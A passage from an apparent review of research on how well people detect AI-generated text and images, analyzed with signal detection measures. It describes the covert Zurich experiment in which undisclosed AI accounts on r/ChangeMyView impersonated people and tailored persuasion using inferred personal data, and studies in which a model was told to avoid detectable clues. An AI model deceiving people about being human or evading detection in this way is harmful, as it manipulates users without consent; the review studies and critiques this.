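GPT-5's own scores as a judge are too low for another reason. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from four judgments in each order. To avoid infinite values, they used a standard correction, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. Four hits out of four then become 4.5/5, or 90%, and no false alarms become 10%, so even a judge who never makes a mistake gets a d′ of only 2.56.

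GPT-5 was close to this ceiling. Reversing the correction implies that it chose correctly in roughly nine pairs out of ten, which corresponds to a single-text d′ of about 1.9. The correction changes the human results much less.

### Missing information and unused information

GPT-5's success as a judge and the statistical classifier's 92.5% accuracy both indicate that the texts contained evidence of whether a human or an AI wrote them, but most people didn't use it well.

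Sorting the texts successfully proves that they contain information distinguishing human from AI writing, but that information may still be there when a person or a machine fails. The classifier used 12 features, so even if it had scored 50%, the texts might have differed in a feature it didn't use.

Zhao and colleagues also worked out which features the judges relied on, by predicting their choices from the differences between the two answers. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Judges made little use of those two clues and kept giving weight to length, apparently because they expected AI to write like older models.

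People who often used chatbots relied on punctuation and typos when looking for the AI answer, which may be why they found it more often than others did. This suggests that experience can change which clues people look for, although frequent users may differ from other people in other ways.

Asking people which clues they used is not a good substitute for this analysis. When they looked for GPT-5's answers, the match between the features they mentioned and the features that predicted their choices was no better than chance.

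The comparison with the classifier is somewhat unfair to people, because the classifier learned from labeled pairs while people had one attempt and no practice. Two other features of the experiment limit how far the GPT-5 results generalize to newer AI text. Nobody asked the models to imitate a person, whereas a persona made GPT-4.5 *more* convincing than real people in a live conversation test. Zhao and colleagues also collected new human answers for the GPT-5 pairs, so part of the drop in d′ between the two models could be due to the human writers rather than the models.

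### Readers who are good at it

An average over many readers can also hide a few very good ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-presentations with only 50 to 52% accuracy. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, instead looked for the best human detectors. They hired freelancers to read newspaper and magazine articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by AI models given the headline and subtitle of a human article.

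In the first experiment, four readers who never used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human articles as AI, for a d′ of about 0.1. Five readers who used chatbots for writing or editing labeled 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human articles as AI, for a d′ of about 3.3.

However, Russell and colleagues had chosen those five partly for their scores in this experiment, which inflates the 3.3. One was the top scorer in a pilot with five readers. The other four came from a group of ten people with a background in writing or editing who often used chatbots. To qualify, each had to classify at least four of five difficult articles correctly, and then at least 90% of the full set of 60. Six of the ten failed, so frequent use of ChatGPT for writing doesn't make someone an accurate detector, and the paper's title overstates the finding.

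The remaining four experiments are a fairer test, because the same five readers judged 240 new articles. The AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with extra paraphrasing, and o1-pro, then a new OpenAI reasoning model. The readers caught 86% of the AI articles and mislabeled 6% of the human ones as AI. They received no training or feedback, and their pooled d′ was 2.6.

In the last experiment, o1-pro wrote the AI articles with instructions to avoid the clues the readers had listed. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87% of them. Across all five experiments, the group's majority vote misclassified one of the 150 AI articles and none of the 150 human ones. These results refute any general claim that people can't recognize text from these models.

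The fifth reader shows how a skilled person can appear to have no skill. After doing well in the first three experiments, this reader labeled as AI only 5 of 30 articles written by o1-pro, and none of the 30 written to avoid the clues. The reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author. In the first of these two sets, the reader didn't label any human articles as AI, so the five correct labels still indicate some ability (a corrected d′ of about 1.2). In the second set, the only article the reader labeled as AI was by a human, so the labels alone can't show how much ability was left.

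The less skilled readers also paid attention to the text. They took any unusual word for a sign of AI, while the good detectors knew which words the models overuse. The less skilled readers thought people made fewer grammatical errors than AI, and they raised many false alarms by attributing any neutral tone to AI.

The reading conditions also helped, because the readers worked more carefully than most people do when they read a forum comment. They earned $2 per article, got through 8 to 12 an hour, and had to highlight clues and write a paragraph explaining each decision.

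### Good detectors in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 language-technology researchers and students on nearly 9,000 examples in their native languages. Participants averaged 87.6% accuracy. Most of the tasks showed a human and an AI text side by side, which makes a given accuracy easier to reach than with single texts. An accuracy of 87.6% corresponds to a d′ of 1.63 for pairs, compared with 2.31 for single texts judged with a neutral threshold.

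Results varied a good deal with the kind of text. Five people who compared human and GPT-4o answers from a Chinese question site were right at least 99% of the time. One person who compared 600 pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts was right about 50.7% of them. The interval for that person's d′ is about −0.12 to 0.17, so this is much stronger evidence of inability than most studies in the review provide, though it applies to only one reader and one kind of text.

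One person who labeled Arabic tweets individually got a similar score, 50.1%, but for a different reason. Wang and colleagues report separate accuracies for human and AI tweets in four dialects.

| Dialect | AI tweets called AI | Human tweets called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 56% | 48% | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Moroccan | 51% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Levantine | 36% | 31% | 0.15 | 0.43 |
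| Gulf | 29% | 19% | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI tweets were harder to recognize than the human ones, but the gap appears only in the Levantine and Gulf dialects, where the reader was reluctant to answer "AI". The reader's hit rate was lowest for Gulf tweets, yet d′ for those tweets was, if anything, the highest of the four. All four d′ values are small and imprecise. So even in a private sorting task, one person's threshold for answering "AI" can shift considerably from one batch of texts to the next.

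### Whether training sharpens judgment or spreads suspicion

People who have just had a lesson on AI text will probably catch more of it, but that might be only because they call more texts AI. Early attempts at training had little effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* mentions that training people on text from GPT-3, an older model, raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested feedback instead of lessons. They had GPT-4o continue Czech texts of many genres, from blogs to fiction, in the same style. They then showed 255 Czech speakers 17 pairs of roughly 100-word passages, one the real continuation and the other GPT-4o's, and asked which a human had written. One randomly chosen group learned the answer after every pair, and the other learned its results only at the end.

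People chose correctly 55.5% of the time without feedback (d′ = 0.20) and 65.1% of the time with it (d′ = 0.55). Since they had to choose between two texts in each trial, the gain can't come from saying "AI" more often. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial. Without feedback, the odds didn't change reliably. Since every pair was new, people must have learned something that carried over to other texts.

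Participants also said which passage was easier to read, and many seem to have assumed that the easier one was human. Those who received feedback learned, among other things, to rely less on this assumption. The odds of a correct answer were higher when participants found the human passage easier to read: almost eight times as high without feedback, and about three times as high with it.

People without feedback also made more mistakes when they felt more confident, and a few were consistently wrong. Both results suggest that they had noticed real differences but misread them, as many people did in the three-party Turing test. Milička and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement lasted or carried over to another model's text.

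The clearest attempt to separate sensitivity from suspicion after a lesson used images rather than texts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US government analysts on 40 images before a 30-minute lesson and 40 after it. The lesson covered flaws such as distorted hands, waxy skin, impossible shadows and objects that couldn't work. It used 50 AI images but only seven real ones, which could easily have made the analysts too ready to call any image AI.

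Their d′ rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). Their criterion fell by 0.12, a small shift towards answering "AI". This shift could be chance (p = 0.23), but with 32 people a real shift of that size is also quite possible.

The paper's headline figures, gains of 9 percentage points in overall accuracy and 14.2 points on real images, are less reliable than this analysis. Half of the analysts saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. The headline figures come from the interaction between group and time, which in this design measures whether set A was easier than set B. If set A was easier, the interaction would be positive even if the lesson had no effect.

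Averaging the two groups before and after the lesson removes the difference between the sets. The regression results then give these approximate rates:

| | AI images called AI | Real images called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 77.5% | 36% | 1.11 |
| After the lesson | 85.5% | 33% | 1.50 |

The increase in d′ agrees well with the published 0.36. Overall accuracy rose by about 5.5 points. Most of the gain came from AI images, although Kamali and colleagues report that it came from real ones. Their main conclusion still holds, because if the analysts had only lowered their threshold to reach 85.5% hits, their false alarm rate would have risen to about 48%, but it fell slightly. The study had no group without a lesson, so practice on the first 40 images may explain some of the improvement.

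Other lessons have had mixed effects. Kamali and colleagues describe training on AI-generated faces that raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on the fakes and lowered it by 5 points on real faces. The trainees probably got somewhat better at telling the two apart. If someone who called 50% of fakes and 30% of real faces fake only became more willing to say "fake", they would catch 20 points more of the fakes but also mislabel 20 points more of the real faces. Several similar courses also made people more suspicious of real faces, and written checklists without examples produced no significant improvement.

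Russell and colleagues turned their best readers' advice into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o to use in judging the texts. Over all five experiments, its hit rate rose from 71% to 76% and its false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 8.7%. Its d′ was about 2.1 with or without the guidebook, so only its threshold for calling a text AI had shifted.

### The human texts in the comparison

Every d′ in these experiments depends on the human texts as much as on the AI ones. Russell and colleagues used professionally edited articles, so typos helped little. Zhao and colleagues used answers that volunteers had typed into an online test, and typos were among the best clues. The same AI model could therefore be easier to recognize when its texts are compared with one group's writing than with another's.

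The choice of writers can greatly affect the results of detection software. *Who Wrote This?* describes a test of seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI, but only 11.6% after the essays had received AI assistance. Human readers may not share this bias, but researchers can't test for it if all their human texts come from fluent professionals.

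Writers may also change how they write when they expect someone to check for AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, and all of them could use a chatbot. Twelve saw a notice that a detection tool would analyze their submission, and nine didn't. Then 251 judges compared pieces from the two groups in pairs and chose the one "written by a human". The judges, who didn't know that both writers had a chatbot, picked the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons.

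Most writers in both groups had pasted in text from the chatbot almost word for word, so the test measured which group's pieces seemed more human, not whether people could tell human work from AI work. The warned writers spent longer on the task and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, and some wrote without it. Tabach found no clear difference between the groups in features such as sentence length, vocabulary or contractions.

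The effect is less certain than the published p-value of 0.0002 suggests, because the calculation treats the 1,999 choices as independent when they concern only 41 pieces by 21 people. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked this person's two pieces as human about three quarters of the time. Without those two pieces, the warned group's share falls to 52.1%, and even the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.07. Judges picked individual pieces as human between 30% and 76% of the time, so replacing a few writers in either group could have changed the result.

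Still, the experiment shows two ways in which a collection of "human" texts can distort d′. If writers know about a detector and try to sound human, their texts may be easier to tell from AI text than ordinary writing. If some of them secretly use a chatbot, the measured d′ will be too low. For example, a reader with 70% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.81. If AI wrote a tenth of the supposedly human texts, the measured false alarm rate rises to 16% and d′ falls to 1.52, because the study counts some correct answers as mistakes.

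Researchers can largely avoid this contamination by using old texts, as in the study of AI-generated web content. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of detection software, uses texts from before ChatGPT's release. The AI texts must then match the human texts in topic and period, or readers could tell them apart by references to recent events.

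## Experiments that attach AI labels to content

In a labeling experiment, researchers tell participants who made each item, not always truthfully, instead of asking them to work it out as in a sorting task. Different readers see the same text presented as human-made, as AI-made or without a label, and rate its quality, its accuracy or their trust in the author. These experiments measure how people treat work they believe is AI-made, but researchers sometimes draw conclusions from them about whether people can recognize AI-made work.

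### Separating the text from the label

If readers rate AI texts labeled "AI" lower than human texts labeled "human", either the writing or the label could be the reason. Researchers can separate the two by also labeling some AI texts "human" and some human texts "AI".

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind with 556 people and 30 pairs of short passages. One passage in each pair came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote the other. Participants chose the passage that better matched a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet.

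| Labels | AI passage chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Averaging the last two rows cancels out the effect of the labels, because each passage carried the human label in one row and the AI label in the other. The average, 54.7%, is close to the 55.3% from readers who saw no labels, and both suggest a slight preference for GPT-4's passages. Swapping the labels changed the result by 13.7 points, the gap between the two rows. A study with only correct labels would have found no reliable preference, because the preference for GPT-4's passages and the effect of the labels nearly canceled out.

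The word "AI" may not account for the whole gap, because the human label also named Queneau, and readers may have deferred to a famous author. Haverals and Martin got similar results with plainer labels, but only when AI models were the judges.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found the same combination in news headlines. Without labels, Americans rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human originals, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. An AI label lowered ratings by about 2.7 percentage points, whether a human or AI had written the headline.

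### Why ratings don't measure detection

Haverals and Martin never mentioned AI to the readers who saw no labels. A reader who recognized GPT-4's style at once could still have thought it wrote better Cockney, so the 55.3% is compatible with any value of d′.

Even people who are sure of the source may not let it affect their ratings. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, others saw a label saying a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it. Yet the labels didn't significantly affect how much the message changed people's minds, how accurate they found it or whether they would share it. Readers who rate unlabeled AI and human texts equally may likewise notice the difference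 and not care about it.

Shen and colleagues found something similar among unlabeled posts. They picked out 50 posts that people were still quite willing to share (0.65 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) even though people thought the posts were about 90% likely to be AI.

Lower ratings under an AI label don't show that people can detect AI, because readers learn the answer from the label. People who believe a false label may still have some ability to detect AI. Suppose a reader thinks that labels are right 95% of the time and sees an AI text labeled "human". The reader should reject the label only if their impression of the text favors AI by more than 19 to 1. For a reader with a d′ of 1, only 0.7% of AI texts give an impression that strong, so this reader would accept nearly every false "human" label.

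In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) drew a conclusion about detection from brain activity instead of ratings. They showed 30 people AI and real faces with a correct label, a false label or no label. Three measures of brain response did not clearly differ between AI and real faces, and the researchers wrote in the caption of their first figure that observers "cannot tell an AI-generated face from a real one".

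But Mitrevska and colleagues had selected the AI faces because they looked artificial. In an earlier study, an average of 84% of raters had placed the selected faces above 70 on a scale from 0 ("definitely human") to 100 ("definitely AI"). That study included no real faces, so it can't provide a d′, but its ratings give little support to the claim that people can't tell. The later study's 30 participants also rated how likely each face was to be AI, but the paper doesn't report their ratings of the unlabeled faces, which would have tested the claim directly.

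Another finding in the paper also counts against the claim. A brain response associated with re-evaluation was larger when the label contradicted the face's true source than when there was no label. If viewers had no information about the source, a false label couldn't have seemed more contradictory than a correct one. The evidence for this effect is weak, since its interval just includes zero. The AI and real faces also came from collections with different backgrounds, which could have revealed the source.

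### The disclosure penalty

The disclosure penalty is the drop in ratings when people learn, or are led to believe, that AI made something. The largest set of experiments is about creative writing. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the work, reported no meaningful effect. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, a later paper by the same researchers, covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and reports a consistent penalty, averaging 6.2% according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. The label seems to lower ratings by making the writing feel less authentic.

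The penalty for images on social media is also modest. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the images by 0.15 and 0.11. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the label "false" lowered ratings of headlines by 9.3 points, over three times as much as the AI label did.

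Some experiments find that an AI label lowers ratings on some measures but not others. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a label on an article about a policy proposal made readers think it was less accurate and lowered their interest in it, but didn't significantly change their support for the policy. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labels had no reliable effect on how people rated two short stories. But when readers thought a story was by AI, they assumed it had taken much less time to write, and those who disliked AI were less willing to recommend it. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made correct scientific information less credible but made misinformation more credible.

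The penalty also depends on what people take "AI-generated" to mean. In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some readers that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, and the penalty disappeared. It remained when they said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they gave no explanation. If someone is accused of using AI without further detail, readers will therefore probably assume that AI chose the topic and wrote everything, even if the author only used a chatbot to fix the grammar.

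People who already suspect AI still seem to react when someone confirms it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants in which disclosure reduced trust whether or not people had suspected AI beforehand. Suspicion alone must therefore have reduced trust less than certainty would. This fits the idea that readers give authors the benefit of the doubt, and it means an accusation can do harm even among readers who already suspected AI.

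### The cost of a false accusation

The AI label hurt human-written headlines about as much as AI-written ones, so a false label harms innocent authors. In the threshold formula, this harm makes a false accusation worse, so a considerate reader should want stronger evidence before making one. The harm per reader is small for a news headline but can be much larger for a personal message, such as the emails from Alex in Zhu and Molnar's experiments.

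The penalty won't make every reader more cautious about accusing a writer, because those who think AI users deserve to lose their readers' trust also have more to gain from a correct accusation. These experiments measured ratings, not accusations, so they don't show whether disapproval of AI does more to discourage accusations or to encourage them.

Estimates of the harm are less reliable when people form their own beliefs about the source. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photo or a matching AI image. Among people who thought the image was AI, demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower and opinions of its quality were similarly lower, even when the photo was real. But the researchers didn't control what each person believed, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker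 to think its photo was fake.

There is good evidence that people's opinions of a work are correlated with their beliefs about its source. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed a test on a popular blog in which more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made and then named their favorite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, after accounting for differences between people and between pictures. The paper also reanalyzed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before judging who wrote it. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit the poem to a human.

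When readers guess whether a work is by a human or AI, their ratings can't show whether liking it makes them think it is human or thinking it is human makes them like it. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports that Czech readers gave poems they believed to be AI an average of 1.6 for imagination, against 2.5 for poems they believed to be human. The paper concludes that bias against AI drives the ratings, but readers may also have guessed "AI" because a poem struck them as unimaginative. Assigning labels at random avoids this problem because readers' opinions of a poem can't affect which label it gets.

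In the picture test, people more often judged a picture to be human-made if they liked it, and this link was about equally strong for AI and human works. In signal detection terms, liking a picture mainly raises the criterion for calling it AI and does little to help people tell AI and human works apart. If readers treat writing the same way, they will wrongly call dull human writing AI more often than lively human writing, and they will be less likely to label good AI text correctly.

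### When only some items carry a label

Platforms can't find and label everything that AI makes. If people know that some AI items carry labels, they may conclude that an item without one is probably human. Suppose that a share p of all items is AI, that a share k of those AI items carries a label, and that no human items do. Then

odds that an unlabeled item is AI = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − k)

If half of all items are AI and half of those have labels, a third of the unlabeled items are AI. For a judge who has a d′ of 1 and treats both errors as equally bad, this raises the best criterion from 0 to 0.69. The hit rate on unlabeled items falls from 69% to 42% and the false alarm rate from 31% to 12%, while d′ stays the same. If partial labeling only changes the base rate that people assume, both rates should fall in this way.

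Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan used these proportions in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six AI images and six real news photos. Some participants saw no labels, and the others saw labels on three of the AI images. Participants rated whether the event in each image had really happened, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Labels lowered ratings of the labeled images by about 0.09 and raised ratings of the unlabeled ones by 0.019.

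The increase is in the predicted direction but very small. Someone who puts the chance that an unlabeled image is AI at 50% should lower it to 33% after learning that half of the AI images have labels, a change of 0.17. But participants didn't know how many images were AI, and many saw some unlabeled images before the first label. They also judged whether an event had happened, not who made the image.

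Ratings rose by 0.024 for real photos and 0.011 for unlabeled AI images. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't distinguish better detection, which would follow if the labels affected only real photos, from a higher criterion.

Results from other experiments differ on how much partial labeling makes unlabeled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found this effect, but Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines. In *It Works When It Works*, the effect on unlabeled AI images was close to zero. The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects of the labels, which implied that unlabeled images were human-made but also made people more skeptical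 in general.

The formula shows how these effects could cancel out. Labels may bring AI to mind for people who, like Zhu and Molnar's readers, hadn't been thinking about it. Suppose a reader who has seen no labels assumes that 20% of images are AI. After seeing some labels, the reader decides that a third are AI and that half of those have labels. The odds that an unlabeled image is AI are then 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 to 4, which is again 20%. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't show that people ignored the labels.

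The closest test with separate hit and false alarm rates measured judgments of truth rather than authorship. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had AI images. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI images, and for the last group, a third of the images were wrongly labeled or wrongly left unlabeled. A hit was believing a true claim, and a false alarm was believing a false one. People's d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels, a barely significant drop. Their average criterion did not differ significantly.

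That average combines posts on which labels had opposite effects. With labels in use, people believed fewer claims that came with AI images, both true and false, as one would expect if they became more reluctant to answer "true". They also believed more false claims that came with human-made images, most of which had no label. These shifts at least partly cancel out in the average criterion, so people's thresholds may have changed even though the average didn't. Belief in true claims with human-made images didn't change reliably, so the results for human-made images don't clearly fit a simple change in threshold.

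To test the base-rate explanation directly, researchers need to ask participants whether AI made each unlabeled item, both when other items are labeled and when none are, and report hits and false alarms separately. Pawelczyk and colleagues included both real and AI images but asked about the events in them. *It Works When It Works* did ask about the source, but its result for unlabeled images covers only AI ones, so it gives no false alarm rate. Neither experiment shows whether labeling only some items leaves d′ unchanged.

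## Covert field deployments in which nobody complained

In a covert field deployment, researchers place AI-written text among people who believe they are dealing with other people. The text is unlabeled and nobody asks whether an AI wrote it, so the researchers learn of a suspicion only if someone voices it unprompted. These studies resemble everyday life more closely than laboratory tasks do, but they reveal much less about what people privately think.

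### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The best-known case is the University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers had AI accounts answer 1,061 posts without revealing that AI had written the comments.

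Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how they produced each comment. An AI model first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Some of the remaining posts, chosen at random, went to models that received only the post. Others went to models that also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The rest went to a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the winning reply wasn't harmful, and it appeared on the forum after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

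Some of these steps also removed clues. Screening out recent events hid how outdated the models' knowledge was, and the delay hid their speed. The researcher who read each comment could have blocked any with leftover chatbot boilerplate, although the abstract mentions only a check for harm. Readers might have reacted differently to cruder AI comments.

More than half of the posts later disappeared from the forum, so the researchers dropped them and analyzed the remaining 478. The AI comments won deltas 17% of the time when the models were given only the post, 18% when they also had personal information and 9% after training on past winners, compared with 3% for human comments. The researchers wrote in the abstract that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". They took this as confirmation that AI text is hard to tell from human text, and as a hint that networks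 of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

The experiment caused an outcry because nobody had consented to take part and some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the researchers argued disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, but the forum's moderators filed a complaint and the university formally warned the principal investigator. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers then decided not to publish.

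### A rule against accusing

The forum's rules probably discouraged people from voicing suspicions. The moderators told members about the experiment on April 26, 2025, in an announcement preserved as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). They included a note clarifying, for that post only, that Rule 3 didn't prevent members from discussing fake AI accounts. Such a note makes sense only if calling another user an AI would normally have broken the rule.

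This is good but indirect evidence that the forum prohibited accusations during the experiment. The announcement doesn't quote Rule 3 or say how long the rule had covered AI. There is also no confirmation that moderators removed accusations against the Zurich accounts. An anonymous commenter on another site claims that one user had such a comment removed, but that is hearsay. If moderators did remove it, someone who searched the threads afterwards could have missed the accusation. *Can AI Change Your View?* doesn't say whether or how the researchers searched the threads.

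The forum also banned undisclosed AI, so a member who suspected one of the accounts had a legitimate complaint but apparently wasn't allowed to make it in the thread. In the two-stage model, the rule against accusing lowers the voicing rate but needn't affect suspicion.

Moderators of other forums have similar reservations about public accusations. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators from communities that restrict AI content, including two from r/ChangeMyView. A moderator of a political forum complained that the mere possibility of AI led users to accuse each other of using it, and called such accusations "a form of incivility".

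### A member who noticed and didn't report it

At least one member says he did identify a Zurich account as a bot. Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator of r/ChangeMyView, was an ordinary user during the experiment. He told Community Signal, a podcast about online communities, that he had become interested in an account that was active in some of the same discussions. He suspected a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but the comments made no sense as propaganda. "I clearly identified one of the bot accounts as a bot account," he said. He didn't report it, and felt bad about that when the experiment became public.

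MacGregor told this story after he had learned which accounts were AI, so he may have remembered a vague doubt as a firm conclusion. One case also can't show how common such suspicions were. But if he remembers correctly, it can be true that users "never raised concerns" even though one of them had recognized an AI account. Rule 3 doesn't fully explain his silence, since he could have reported the account privately.

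He had seen the same account in several discussions, but most readers of a single thread had less to go on. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 archived comments from the experiment, spread over 1,515 threads. The middle half were between 200 and 256 words long, a regularity that nobody could notice from one comment. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal experience. A reader who looked through an account's history might have found inconsistent claims.

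Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the AI comments with human counterarguments from the forum. On average, the AI comments appealed to authority more often, were more adversarial, and relied more on outside sources than on experience. These averages don't show how reliably anyone could classify a single comment, but they suggest that the comments contained some clues to their source, whether or not readers used them.

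People who decide that they are talking to an AI can also leave. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI agent that commented under YouTube videos about diet culture and the "manosphere" from an account that openly said it was an AI. Some users agreed with its comments and others argued with it. One replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and didn't engage further, and the researchers think it very likely that the disclosure put off other users too. This deployment wasn't covert, so users had little reason to expose the account. Still, people who stop replying make no accusation, whether they worked out that an account was AI or read it in the profile.

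### The accounts that Reddit removed

The Zurich researchers launched 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, Ho reports. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but nobody else there sees its posts. MacGregor says the other 13 "got through the Reddit filters". According to the moderators' announcement, Reddit's administrators had removed accounts for violating the site's terms of service.

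In Alpert and Adams (2025), *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, Reddit's chief legal officer likewise says the company detected "many of these fake accounts". None of these sources mentions complaints from users, so the bans aren't evidence that people noticed anything. They may not even be evidence that Reddit recognized AI writing, because a spam filter can flag an account based on its behavior alone.

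The bans do affect how to interpret the users' silence, because people could accuse only the accounts they could see. The 13 remaining accounts were the ones that looked least suspicious to Reddit. If human readers react to some of the same signs, such as a new account posting long comments at a steady rate, the filters had already removed the accounts users were most likely to challenge.

The bans also make it hard to count how many comments people could have challenged. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive covers 33 accounts, so it must include some that Reddit banned, and users may never have seen some of those accounts' comments. The moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments.

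### What zero accusations can rule out

Suppose that each of the 478 analyzed posts gave one person, its author, a single independent chance to suspect AI and say so publicly. If s is the share of these people who suspected AI and v is the voicing rate, the probability of no accusations at all is

(1 − s × v)<sup>478</sup>

This falls below 5% once s × v exceeds 0.62%. With 95% confidence, fewer than about one author in 160 both suspected AI and said so. The number who suspected it but kept quiet depends on the voicing rate, which nobody measured. The table gives the largest share of authors who could have suspected AI, consistent with nobody saying so, for different voicing rates and numbers of independent chances.

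| Voicing rate | 478 posts | 1,061 posts | 13 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 21% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 1.4% | no limit |
| 5% | 12% | 5.6% | no limit |
| 1% | 62% | 28% | no limit |
| 0.5% | no limit | 56% | no limit |

If people voiced 1% of their suspicions, up to 62% of the authors could have suspected AI without anyone saying so. A rule against accusations makes such a low rate plausible.

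The right number of chances is also debatable. The column for 1,061 posts applies if the researchers would have noticed an accusation in the threads they dropped from the analysis. The last column applies if people accuse accounts rather than individual comments. A doubtful reader may check the account's history, and a history that reassures one reader will probably reassure the next. In the extreme case, every reader of a given account reaches the same verdict, which leaves only 13 independent chances. The absence of accusations would then be consistent with readers suspecting a fifth of the accounts, even if they voiced every suspicion.

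Many more people than the original posters read these comments, and any of them could have objected, so a defender of the Zurich claim could reasonably count their silence as evidence too. With ten independent readers per post, the limit on s × v falls to 0.06%, and at a voicing rate of 1%, at most 6% of readers could have been suspicious. But this argument needs a voicing rate for bystanders, who have less at stake than the person whose view is under attack. If only one suspicious bystander in 2,000 would break a forum rule to say so, the lack of complaints again puts no limit on how many were suspicious.

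The calculation also assumes that all the authors were human. Alpert and Adams object that the experiment didn't control for other bots, so the AI accounts may sometimes have been arguing with AI. If a quarter of the 478 authors were bots that would never accuse anyone, the limit would rise from 0.62% to 0.83%. A more important assumption is that accusations stayed visible until the researchers could count them. If any were removed or made in private reports, the true number would be higher than zero.

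Even a perceptive reader had good reason to assume that the accounts were human. The researchers estimated that the 13 surviving accounts together posted 10 to 15 times a day in a forum with about 7,000 daily posts, a base rate of roughly 0.2%. For a judge with a d′ of 1 who considers both kinds of error equally bad, the best criterion would be 6.2, and almost no AI comment would give an impression that strong. MacGregor describes other people's bots as a daily problem, so they would have raised the base rate, perhaps considerably. But even at a base rate of 5%, such a judge should hardly ever answer "AI".

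### How often did people accuse humans?

The Zurich researchers compared their accounts' deltas with those of human users, but the abstract contains no such comparison for accusations. Without one, nobody can tell whether zero accusations is low. Suppose one in a thousand human comments draws an accusation of AI use, and AI comments draw them five times as often. The expected number of accusations in 478 AI comments would then be 2.4, with a 9% chance of seeing none. Users could therefore have accused AI comments much more often than human ones without the experiment showing it.

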